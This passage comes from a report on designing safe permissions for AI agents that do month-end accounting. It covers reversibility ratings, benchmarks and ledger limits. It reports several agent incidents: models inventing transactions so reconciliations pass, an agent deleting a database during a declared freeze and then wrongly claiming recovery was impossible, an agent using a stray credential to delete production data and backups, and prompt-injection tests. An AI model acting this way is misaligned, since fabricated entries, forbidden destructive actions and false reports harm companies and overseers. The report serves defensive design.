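A draft can also reach outsiders without anyone sending it. Suppose the accountants keep their draft adjustments in a workbook, and one cell feeds an online report that the bank can open. The agent enters the $240,000, notices that the entry has no invoice number and removes it ten minutes later. This restores the workbook, but the bank could see a ratio of 3.02 for those ten minutes. To the agent, the edit looks the same as any other change to a draft.

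Before rating cell edits as R1, the team needs a list of everything that reads from the workbook, including linked spreadsheets, dashboards and scheduled emails. The team can also feed the report from a separate, approved copy, so that edits to the working file stay private.

If the software does not keep earlier versions, a company can save them itself. Waghmare and Sufi allow an R1 rating on this basis if the company specifies what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the copy. The system must confirm the save before the call goes ahead, and if the save fails, the call keeps its original class. A backup cannot lower the class of a disclosure, and restoring a backup carelessly can erase a colleague's later work.

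### Small edits that add up

An agent can change a total substantially through edits that each look minor. Suppose the example company has recorded all its September expenses in draft, including the contractors' work, and lets the agent change any draft accrual by up to $10,000 without review. The agent applies an outdated hourly rate and reduces 48 accruals by $5,000 each. Each edit is within the limit and can be undone, but together they raise pre-tax income by $240,000, lower the loan ratio from 3.02 to 2.90 and qualify two executives for a bonus.

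Undoing 48 edits is also harder than undoing one. Accountants may have corrected some of the accruals since, and restoring the old versions would erase those corrections. If the CFO has already used the total in the bank's certificate, the edits can no longer be undone as a group, although the software can still restore each accrual.

The company therefore has to ask the five questions about the total effect of the agent's calls as well as about each call. It can save pre-tax income and EBITDA each time a person reviews them, recalculate both after every edit, and treat any change from the saved values above a set amount as a separate action. The running total should carry over between sessions, or the agent could make 12 of the edits on each of four days without reaching the limit. The company should also add up the sizes of the changes, ignoring plus and minus signs, so that offsetting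 errors do not cancel out.

Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a "session guard" that also takes earlier calls into account. Once an agent has read data, the guard raises any call to R4 if it could send data out, unless the company has approved every destination. The guard tracks where information could go but not how far a total has moved, so a finance team would have to build the running total itself.

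### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a program called a server offers tools and the agent's application calls them. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | Question it answers | If the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
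| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, and not only add to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

The defaults treat a tool without hints as potentially destructive, but many servers provide no hints, and applications differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A hint can also be false, since a developer can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* advises applications never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

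None of the four hints covers whether a change can be undone. Developers have proposed adding a "reversibleHint", according to MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026). A fixed hint would still not show how timing affects whether a change can be undone. Whether hints should be allowed to change between calls is listed as an open question in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026).

Waghmare and Sufi translate trusted hints into their own classes. Read-only tools become R0 and tools that deal with the outside world become R4. The remaining tools become R3 if they can destroy something and R1 if they cannot. No combination of hints produces R2.

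The translation works badly for accounting. A tool that posts accruals to a company's own ledger adds data, destroys nothing and deals with no outside system. Accurate hints would therefore give it an R1 rating, which wrongly implies that the agent can erase the entry. A tool that closes the books for September might have the same hints and rating, although only someone with authority can reopen the month.

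To see how much the hints leave out, Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, using AI models to help draft and check the ratings. They rated 333 tools R0, 115 R4, and the other 88 in the three classes in between. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 (about 25%) had a different class under the hints, which was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33.

Some differences between the hints and the list don't matter in practice. If an agent must ask before any call rated R2 or above, the hints and the list lead to different approval requirements for 61 tools. Under the hints, the agent could freely use 20 tools that need approval under the list. Half of those 20 are rated irreversible in the list but marked read-only in the hints. The other 41 tools would need approval under the hints but not under the list.

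These are differences between two sets of labels, and Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that theirs are always right. They used the November 2025 version of the hints, although a newer specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), dated July 28, was already available.

### How reliable the ratings are

Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 tools from the list. He rated 148 and left two undecided because he lacked evidence about how they worked. The two were from the payments company Stripe, one for setting up a payment recipient and one for converting currency. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the list, 67 were higher and six were lower.

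This check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and he approved an AI model's suggested ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The pattern of disagreement is still useful, but the 51% match is not an estimate of the list's accuracy, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool and only a small share of the R0 tools.

| Class in the list | Tools rated in the review | Same class in the review |
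|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The review's ratings mostly matched the list's on which tools are harmless and which are irreversible. The review raised all but one of the R1 ratings to a higher class. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. Posting and closing fall in the middle classes, so a company should expect its accountants to disagree about them. It should write down the assumptions behind each rating, such as "R2 while September is open and the agent can prepare a correcting entry".

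Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether the ratings would help stop harmful actions. They used records of 2,158 earlier test runs to work out which calls would have required an agent following their scheme to ask a person. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Some included a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these Waghmare and Sufi could link it to a particular action.

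| Rule | Attack-linked actions stopped for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before calls that change something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Five classes with the session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The five classes and the guard caught 11 more actions but required nine more requests. All 11 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these visits as ordinary reading, the result fell back to 18. No agent or person responded to the requests, so the test does not show what would have happened after a pause.

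The banking tests are more relevant to finance, though there were few of them. In these tests, each rule caught all six attack-linked actions and made eight requests in the 16 runs without an attack. The more elaborate scheme therefore had no advantage there over asking before every change, and it did not reduce the number of requests across the whole test. The case for sorting a finance agent's operations depends on knowing which changes are expensive to correct, which this test did not measure.

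### Counting tools and counting calls

It is tempting to sum up an agent's design in one number. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a reversibility ratio for a task:

reversibility ratio = (tools that change nothing + tools whose effects the agent can exactly undo) ÷ all tools available for the task

Suppose the example company's agent has eight tools. Three read records, two edit drafts, one posts entries, one closes periods and one sends email. The tools that read records or edit drafts make up 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625, of the total. If the company adds two more tools for reading records, the ratio rises to 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7, although the agent can still post entries, close periods and send email as before.

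The ratio also depends on how strictly the company defines "undo". Zhai and colleagues require only that an opposite action exists, such as unsetting a flag that was set. Closing a period looks like setting a flag. If the company counts it as reversible, the ratio for the eight tools becomes 0.75, even if the agent has no right to reopen the period and the bank has already seen the figures.

Zhai and colleagues also use the ratio to derive a minimum. In a run of *n* steps, they expect at least (1 − ratio) × *n* to have an unavoidable cost if the user later changes the request in a way that conflicts with them. For the eight-tool agent, that would be 37.5 of every 100 steps. This minimum holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, since an agent that spends 100 steps reading invoices takes no such steps.

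Zhai and colleagues make the useful point that a better AI model still cannot unsend an email, so a company can reduce the harm from irreversible steps only by changing the agent's tools or by leaving those steps until later. They tested their approach with simulated tools for jobs such as planning events and publishing reports, not with a real ledger.

Counting calls instead of tools gives a much more reassuring figure. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Only 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

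The rate in finance could be very different from this average. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, while finance and accounting made up 4.0%, or about 40,000, according to the software vendor Cosmic, which republished Anthropic's figures. The share of finance calls that were irreversible could be anywhere from zero to 20%, at which point finance would account for all 8,000 irreversible calls.

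Claude also judged each call by itself, with the context that came with it, and could not follow a whole session. Neither Claude nor Anthropic could see everything customers had connected to their agents. A call that changes a spreadsheet cell would probably look reversible even if the cell fed a report for the bank. Anthropic notes that tasks with many repeated calls have more weight in the sample than tasks with only a few.

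A rate per call also falls when an agent does more harmless work. Suppose the example company's agent makes 1,000 calls during the close, of which 900 read records, 85 edit drafts, 13 post entries, one closes September and one emails the loan calculation to the bank. Only the email is irreversible, so the rate of irreversible calls is 0.1%. If the agent reads every record twice, the rate drops to about 0.05%, even though the agent still sends the bank the same email about a $17.4m loan.

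### Severity is a separate question

Waghmare and Sufi do not treat their classes as a measure of harm. A compensable action can do serious damage before anyone compensates for it, and an irreversible one may not matter. Sending a supplier a thank-you email and permanently closing a month whose figures are all correct are both irreversible, but may cause no trouble. An agent that overwrites the draft EBITDA an hour before the CFO signs the bank's certificate has made a restorable edit that could have serious consequences.

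Anthropic had Claude assess both the reversibility of calls and, separately, their risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records had an average risk of 4.4, even though reading a record doesn't change it, while calls that sent meeting reminders, which can't be taken back, averaged 1.7. Anthropic considers the scores more useful for comparing actions than as exact measurements.

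A company's list of its agent's tools should therefore give each tool's class and the worst harm a wrong call could do. The example company can measure that harm by the decisions that depend on its figures. Its correct EBITDA is $5.76m and its correct pre-tax income is $760,000. An overstatement of $40,000 is enough to hide the breach of the loan limit, and one of $140,000 is enough to trigger the unearned bonus. Posting a $500 accrual and posting a $240,000 accrual are both R2, but only a mistake in the larger one could hide the breach or trigger the bonus.

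## How far an agent's accounting and its own caution can be relied on

The example company needs to know how often its agent makes errors large enough to hide the loan breach, and whether the agent would stop and ask before acting on one. Researchers have tested AI models' accounting on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with graded answers. They have tested much less often whether a model doing accounting stops when it should.

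### Month-end work at ten invented companies

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests nine AI models on 160 tasks from the month-end close. The tasks are set in ten invented companies, each with its own accounts, spreadsheets and PDFs. The model gets a short request like one an accountant might get from a manager. It has to find the right files itself (7.5 per task on average) and can use 91 tools, including simple accounting software. Another AI model marks its answer against an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria per task, such as whether it gives a certain total as $23,500.00.

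The marking seems sound. Three experts marked 1,687 criteria by hand, and the AI marker agreed with their majority view on 97.1% of them.

The benchmark comes from Mercor, which sells training data for AI models, and Ramp, a finance software company with its own accounting agent. Mercor benefits if the results show a gap that more training data could fill. But 42 accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, created the tasks and solved every one themselves.

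Each model attempted each task eight times. These are the results for the top four models and the lowest-scoring one.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks fully solved in a typical run | Solved at least once in eight runs | Solved in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
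| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.6% is about four of the 160 tasks. Five of the nine models had no task that they solved in all eight runs, and on 93 tasks no model fully succeeded in any run. But Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of tasks.

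The example company's agent prepares accruals, and the models did worst on schedules and accruals. Claude Fable 5 met 51.0% of the criteria in that category, compared with 59.4% for reconciliations.

A bigger budget helped some models much more than others. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with $50, while Muse Spark 1.1 started at 47.2% and gained less than five points. Benchek and colleagues also tested more elaborate software, built with Ramp, that validates tool calls and lets a model hand parts of a task to helper agents. It raised the average score by only 1.2 points. A company therefore can't count on a bigger budget or better software to make a model reliable.

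### Success in one run and success in every run

The last two columns of the table measure different things. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting the contractors' accrual right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all eight attempts are right is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. The chance that at least one is right is almost 100%.

| Chance that one attempt is right | At least one of eight right | All eight right |
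|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | more than 99.9% | 43% |
| 99% | more than 99.9% | 92% |

The "at least one" figure shows what a model can achieve if someone who can recognize the right answer picks it out. That can be good enough for drafting, because an accountant can throw away the bad drafts. But if the agent posts the entry itself, its attempt goes into the ledger whether or not it is right. The work also repeats every month, and an agent with a 95% chance of getting a monthly accrual right has only a 54% chance of completing a year without a mistake. Success in every run is therefore the more useful measure for finalizing.

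Real tasks vary in difficulty, which limits the formula's usefulness. Claude Fable 5 fully solved 9.5% of tasks in a typical run. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have solved about 55% of them at least once in eight runs and practically none in all eight. The real figures were 20.1% and 1.9%, so it solves a few tasks reliably and fails most of them every time. Running an agent several times and comparing the answers may therefore be less helpful than it sounds, because the runs can all produce the same wrong answer.

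An agent would probably do much better than 2.6% on ordinary entries, such as a routine rent accrual. An answer that meets 13 of 14 criteria counts as a failure, even if the missing point is minor. Benchek and colleagues also chose hard tasks, starting with 599 candidates and keeping the companies on which three leading models scored lowest.

The test is too lenient in one respect for judging an agent that can post entries to a ledger. The AI marker receives only the final answer, so a model that takes a wrong step in the accounting software can still get full marks if its answer is right. In a real ledger, someone would have to correct that step.

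Newer models score higher. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5% of criteria met, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4%. These differences are well within the margin of error. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the leaderboard now has 100 tasks and averages four runs instead of three, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 56.4%. It still concludes that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

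Consistency can be much higher in other fields. Mercor (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four runs on 56.3% of the tasks in its benchmark for banking, consulting and legal work. This is only weak evidence about accounting, because the tasks are different and succeeding four times is easier than succeeding eight times. But it does show that low consistency is not a fixed property of AI models, and a company should check for newer results before relying on any of these numbers.

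A single accuracy figure from a vendor doesn't show any of this. DualEntry tested 19 models on 101 accounting workflows, and Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported that the best was 77.3% accurate. DualEntry's co-founder used the result to argue that models need the controls that software like his company's provides. He may be right, but a buyer would still want to know whether the best model fails the same 23% of the work each time. If it does, the buyer can give that work to a person.

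### Errors that build up over a year

APEX-Accounting tests separate tasks, so it does not show how mistakes carry over in real books, where each month starts from the previous month's balances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes how Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, tested this in 2025 with AccountingBench. Models had to close the books of a real business, and Penrose compared their results with a human accountant's work.

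The best models were within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month. By the end of the year they were more than 15% off, because they kept building on earlier misclassifications. When a reconciliation did not balance, some models looked for unrelated transactions or made one up so that the check would pass. Others gave up before finishing a month.

These models are now old, and Penrose used only one company, but the invented transactions are still relevant to agent design. If the only test is whether two totals agree, an agent can pass it by finding the real error or by adding a false entry of the right size.

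### Errors that a check of the totals misses

Models are more likely to put the right amount in the wrong account than to get the amount wrong. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models on reconstructing 118 journal entries that seven organizations had recorded for cryptocurrency transactions. Each model tried each entry three times. Across the 4,248 attempts, the models chose the wrong account for the main accounting decision 1,997 times (47%) but got an amount wrong only 198 times (under 5%). They had a median of 569 accounts to choose from per task, and often picked a generic account where the organization had used a specific one.

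Cryptocurrency entries are unusual, and Khattab and colleagues counted an account as wrong if it differed from the one the organization had used. Some of the choices they counted as wrong may have been acceptable accounting. But in a real company, an acceptable choice that differs from last quarter's can make the two quarters hard to compare.

Suppose the example company's agent does prepare the $240,000 accrual, but debits prepaid expenses, an asset account, instead of contractor expense. The debits equal the credits, and the date and the liability are correct. But no expense reaches the income statement, so pre-tax income stays at $1.0m and the loan ratio at 2.90, as if the agent had never drafted the accrual.

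An entry can also get a high average score when its amounts are wrong. Khattab and colleagues took the correct entries and replaced every amount with 999.99. The entries still balanced, and 113 of the 118 scored 85% or 90% because everything except the amounts was correct. A separate check for material errors caught them. A company that scores its own agent should likewise fail an entry outright for some errors, whatever its average score.

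An entry can also have the right account and amount but cite the wrong documents. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts for invented businesses. The models had to write journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet. On a smaller set of 143 bundles, Google's Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose account and amount were correct.

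Telling the model to cite more carefully lowered that rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while giving it just the relevant documents lowered the rate by 26.4 points. This is a reason to filter a finance agent's documents before it sees them instead of adding another instruction. Otherwise, the audit trail for a correct September accrual may point to August's timesheets.

The models were also poor at totaling their own entries. When Tumpati and colleagues ran the entries from one model, DeepSeek Chat, through a ledger program, the resulting balance sheet was correct 47.3% of the time. The balance sheet the model wrote itself was correct only 6.7% of the time. The example company should therefore let its accounting software calculate pre-tax income and EBITDA rather than copy either figure from the agent's summary.

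In one attempt from APEX-Accounting, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a law firm had correctly recorded the costs it advances to clients. It found a balance of $0.00 in both the cost schedule and the ledger, and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of these costs as an expense, so they were missing from both records. The contractors' accrual is similarly missing from the example company's books, and an agent can't find it by comparing two records that both omit it.

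### Whether an agent stops when it should

Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for clarification. They identify this as a limitation because staff accountants constantly have to judge when to ask. The APEX-Accounting scores therefore don't measure whether an agent would notice that it lacked the information to continue.

In 230 of FinBalance's bundles, Tumpati and colleagues planted a contradiction, such as an invoice whose total does not match its lines. The right response is to report the contradiction and produce no entries. The six models reported a problem in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts (80%) and missed it in the other 270. They correctly identified the type of contradiction in 994 attempts (72% of the total).

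In practice, an agent may do worse than 80%. The models in this test had to state in every answer whether the documents were consistent, and almost a third of the bundles were not. In an ordinary close, contradictions are rarer and the agent may not have been asked to look for them. Newer models may do better, since the six tested, which include GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are older than the best ones now available.

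Pressure to make the totals agree can weaken this caution. Tumpati and colleagues showed three models how their reported balance sheets differed from the ones their own entries implied, and gave them one chance to revise. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the rate at which the models identified contradictions fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 points for Qwen 3 235B, while a 13-point fall for Gemini 3 Flash could have been chance. The models in Penrose's test that invented transactions were under similar pressure. It seems safer to have an agent look for contradictions as a separate task, and to save what it finds, before asking it to reconcile anything.

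Mercor found that models tested on its benchmark for banking, consulting and law would search for missing information they needed in one run and not look for it at all in another.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the model should behave and asks it to take special care with potentially destructive actions. The constitution explains that mistakes can spread further when a model works on its own, so the moment just before such an action is usually the best time to pause for a person's confirmation. Because waiting for people slows the work, it also suggests that Claude keep working where it can and make its choices clear and reversible.

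The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec calls for an agreed scope of autonomy, including which side effects the user will accept and when the model must stop for approval. Someone at the company has to define that scope, so this takes more work than following the general advice about destructive actions.

Both approaches depend on the model recognizing which actions are hard to undo. Posting an accrual or closing September does not look destructive, as the MCP hints showed, and the agent may have no way of knowing that the bank will receive the figure an hour later. A company that wants its agent to be careful at the right moments should give it the close calendar and a list of who uses each figure and when they receive it.

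Written rules also describe what a developer wants, which may differ from what the model does. In January 2025, OpenAI published an early measurement for Operator, an agent that used a web browser for consumers. On 607 tasks involving risky actions such as purchases and emails, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time on average.

The example company's agent posts 13 entries, closes September and emails the bank in a single close. If it had a 92% probability of asking before each of these 15 actions, it would ask before all of them in only 29% of closes. A company whose only protection is the agent asking first therefore needs a rate much closer to 100%. The 92% figure comes from Operator, an old product whose tasks were not accounting, so it is not an estimate for a current finance agent.

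### Judgment and enforced limits

The best argument for relying on a capable model's judgment is that the model can notice problems that no fixed limit covers. A limit can block a posting above a certain amount or into a closed month, but it cannot catch a missing contractors' accrual, because there is no tool call to block. An agent that compared September with August might see that the contractor costs had disappeared and ask why. It could also question an entry that is within every limit but makes no sense. And models are improving quickly, while a list of limits stays the same until someone updates it.

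An agent usually has to doubt its answer before it will ask about it, and many of the errors in these tests come with no sign of doubt. In one APEX-Accounting task, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Because it had misread the report, it had no reason to stop and ask. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the top three models. Most were errors of reasoning like this one, and none involved the use of tools.

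A limit enforced outside the model does not depend on how the model reads a document, so it holds even if someone hides a malicious instruction in an invoice. It also works the same way in the eighth run as in the first. But people have to set the limit correctly, and the earlier ratings of tools showed how much they can disagree about which actions are hard to undo.

A company can use both the agent's accounting and its caution if it lets the agent's judgment add stops for approval but never remove them. If the agent asks about a harmless accrual, an accountant spends a few minutes answering. But the agent should not be the one to decide that a $240,000 posting doesn't need approval, because the company could lose its loan terms as a result.

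More reliable models would make the limits less important, but they would have to be very reliable. Even if the agent got each of its 13 postings right 99% of the time, about one close in eight would contain at least one wrong entry. The example company might accept that for accruals of $500, where even 13 wrong entries would total only $6,500, but not for the contractors' accrual.

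## Setting permissions so that preparing and finalizing are separate

"Do not post to September" could be an instruction in the agent's prompt or a permission setting that locks the month in the ledger. The AI model may not follow the instruction, but the ledger software applies the lock whenever the agent's account tries to post, whatever the model has concluded. The difference may not be apparent until the agent mistakenly tries to post to September, which the lock would block and the instruction would not.

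### A freeze that existed only in the conversation

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. According to SaaStr, the app's database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

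On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, Tom's Hardware reported. The agent had run destructive commands after its queries came back empty. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorization and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval, according to Fortune (2025). It also wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence of the cause.

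Nothing in the software enforced the freeze. The agent could still write to and delete from the database, and SaaStr had not realized that the app used the same database for testing and live data. SaaStr writes that nobody could have enforced a true freeze on Replit at the time.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Both statements were wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A finance team should therefore not rely on an agent to say whether its actions can be undone. If the agent reports that nobody can reopen September, an accountant should check the ledger's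 settings.

The Stack doubted that the loss was as serious as it sounded, because the project was only days old and Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, still called the deletion unacceptable, and the company changed what the agent could do. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can no longer modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy, but it can change the structure of a separate development database. When the user publishes the app, Replit flags any changes that could remove live data and applies them only after the user approves. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, though SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

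### An account for the agent

A ledger allows or blocks each action based on the account making the request. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix recommends giving each agent only the access it needs and enforcing this through the roles of the account it runs under.

Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent in Business Central that turns emailed supplier invoices into draft purchase invoices. The agent has its own user identity, so the records show which actions it took, and administrators choose the permission sets that determine what it can read and change. Microsoft says the agent never posts invoices automatically and that a person must approve any new supplier. In an earlier version of the page, Microsoft also said the agent could not create general ledger accounts.

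In NetSuite, by contrast, an outside agent acts for the user who connected it and has the same permissions as that user, according to Oracle's *Associated Risks, Controls, and Mitigation Strategies*. This can unintentionally defeat segregation of duties. Suppose the example company's controller, who approves accruals, connects Claude to her own account. If her role lets her prepare entries as well as approve them, the agent may be able to do both.

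Oracle limits this risk in several ways. No user can connect an agent by default, and NetSuite logs every use of the tools. Oracle's *Required Features and Permissions* explains that the connection also cannot run under the Administrator role or any role with full permissions, in case someone compromises the outside AI software. But a controller's role can include both posting and approving without having full permissions. Oracle advises customers to create separate roles for different tools but doesn't require it.

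The role matters because NetSuite's standard tools can create and update any record that the web interface offers and the user's role permits, according to Oracle's *MCP Standard Tools SuiteApp*. Celigo's *Set up permissions for non-administrators roles in NetSuite* gives an example role with "Make Journal Entry" set to "Create". The company can't tell from that setting whether a new entry waits for approval or posts immediately, so it should try the role in a test copy of its books.

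Microsoft and Oracle sell the systems they describe, so neither page is an independent test. "Never posts" could mean that the agent's account lacks the right to post, or only that the agent's designers gave it no posting step. A buyer can find out by giving a test user the agent's permission sets and trying to post an invoice as that user.

### Splitting each tool in two

Waghmare and Sufi stress that permission to call a tool does not show that a mistake can be undone. Their classes can still serve as a starting point for permissions. For each operation rated R2 or higher, the designer replaces the single tool with one that prepares the action without changing anything others rely on and another that commits it. By default, the agent gets only the first.

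| Class | Operation | What the agent may do | Who commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Read a ledger account | Read what its work requires | Nobody |
| R1 | Edit a draft accrual | Edit freely, if the system keeps earlier versions | Nobody |
| R2 | Post an accrual while September is open | Save a draft, and perhaps post small entries | A second accountant |
| R3 | Close September | List the finished and unfinished tasks | The controller |
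| R3 | Pay the $60,000 in bonuses | Prepare a payment request | Two people with payment rights |
| R4 | Send the loan calculation to the bank | Save a draft certificate in an internal folder | The CFO |

These are defaults, and a company can be stricter where a mistake would be serious. Editing draft EBITDA is R1, but the company should lock the draft once the CFO starts preparing the bank's certificate from it.

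For the contractors' accrual, the split could work as follows:

1. The agent saves a draft with the date, accounts, amounts and timesheets, and the software gives it a number.
2. The agent asks for draft number 118 to be posted. It has no tool that does more than ask.
3. A second accountant approves the draft under her own login.
4. A small program, the posting service, checks that the draft has not changed since she approved it and that it meets the company's limits. It then posts the entry.

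Only the posting service holds the commit credential, the password or digital key that the ledger requires for posting. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, includes a similar pattern in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of its agentic lens design guidelines. The reviewer uses an approval application, which holds the credentials. AWS sells the services it recommends for this, but a company can separate the credentials in the same way without them.

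Withholding a credential also means storing it where the agent cannot find it. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a mismatched credential during a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It searched the code, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the production database and its backups, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

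The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reported that PocketOS had not realized the token allowed such a deletion. The company eventually recovered its data. The Verge advises caution about the details, some of which came from the chatbot itself. A finance team should still search its shared folders, spreadsheets and scripts for ledger passwords before it lets an agent read them.

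A general-purpose tool can also let an agent finalize what it was only meant to prepare. If an agent can click buttons on a form, as in Dynamics 365, it can still post without its posting tool as long as its account is allowed to press "Post". NetSuite blocks some of these workarounds by preventing its agent tools from switching to another role, running scripts with higher privileges or sending requests to outside addresses.

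Two research systems build similar protections into the software that runs an agent. *L3M* (2026) sets each tool's permissions by the kinds of effect it can have. A developer may label a tool as harder to undo than those effects imply, but the system will not start if the label says it is easier to undo. *MemTX* (2026) blocks an irreversible call while the information behind it is still tentative, and returns the reason so that the agent can resolve the problem and try again. The example company could apply the same rule to the bank's certificate, with a sending tool that is blocked while any entry behind EBITDA is still a draft.

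A company also needs a rule for operations that nobody has considered. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading to creating other agents, and gives each agent lists of permitted and prohibited actions. If a new tool appears on neither list, the safe default is to refuse it.

Letting agents create other agents requires particular care because a helper might have permissions that its creator lacks. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, proposes that an agent called by another agent may do only what both have permission to do. Under this rule, if the accrual agent can't post entries, it also can't get one posted by asking an agent that can.

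### Limits in the ledger software

The posting service or the ledger itself should check every entry against fixed rules and treat any language model's assessment as advisory. AWS warns against leaving this check to a model that reads the same material as the agent, because text hidden in an invoice could cause it to classify a risky request as harmless.

The first rule is that the agent's account should be able to post only to an open month. The agent can also lose access before the accountants do. If the example company closes September on October 10, it could stop the agent's postings on October 7 and leave the last three days to people. This takes one setting in software that lets a company choose who may post to each period.

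A list of allowed accounts can keep an agent from posting to the wrong account. An agent that prepares contractor accruals only needs to debit contractor expense and credit the liability for unbilled costs. If the ledger rejects every other combination, the agent can't mistakenly debit a $240,000 accrual to prepaid expenses, which would overstate profit by that amount. The list has to name specific accounts, because a rule allowing any expense account would let the agent record contractor costs as office rent.

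The third rule limits amounts, and companies often set it for each entry separately.

### How 24 small entries get past a $10,000 limit

Suppose the example company has correctly accrued $10,000 for each of 24 contractors for their September work. Pre-tax income is $760,000 and the loan ratio is 3.02. The agent may post entries of up to $10,000 without approval. It mistakes the accruals for duplicates of invoices already in the books and posts 24 entries to cancel them.

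| Canceling entries posted | Total | EBITDA | Loan ratio | Pre-tax income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $5.76m | 3.02 | $760,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $5.79m | 3.01 | $790,000 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $5.80m | 3.00 | $800,000 |
| 15 | $150,000 | $5.91m | 2.94 | $910,000 |
| 24 | $240,000 | $6.00m | 2.90 | $1,000,000 |

Every entry is within the limit, but the fourth entry hides the breach of the loan agreement, and by the fifteenth the executives qualify for their bonuses. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the limit, because one entry per contractor is a normal way to keep the books.

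A cumulative limit caps the total the agent can post without approval, using the same kind of running total suggested earlier for draft edits. With a limit of $30,000, the first three entries go through and the fourth needs a person's approval. The agent alone can raise EBITDA to at most $5.79m, which still shows the breach. To set the limit, the company takes the distance to the nearest figure that would change a decision, here $40,000, and subtracts a margin. It should recalculate the limit whenever a reviewed total changes.

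The details of the count matter:

- Increases and decreases both count toward the total, as they do for draft edits.
- All agents share one total. Otherwise, two agents with $30,000 each could post $60,000.
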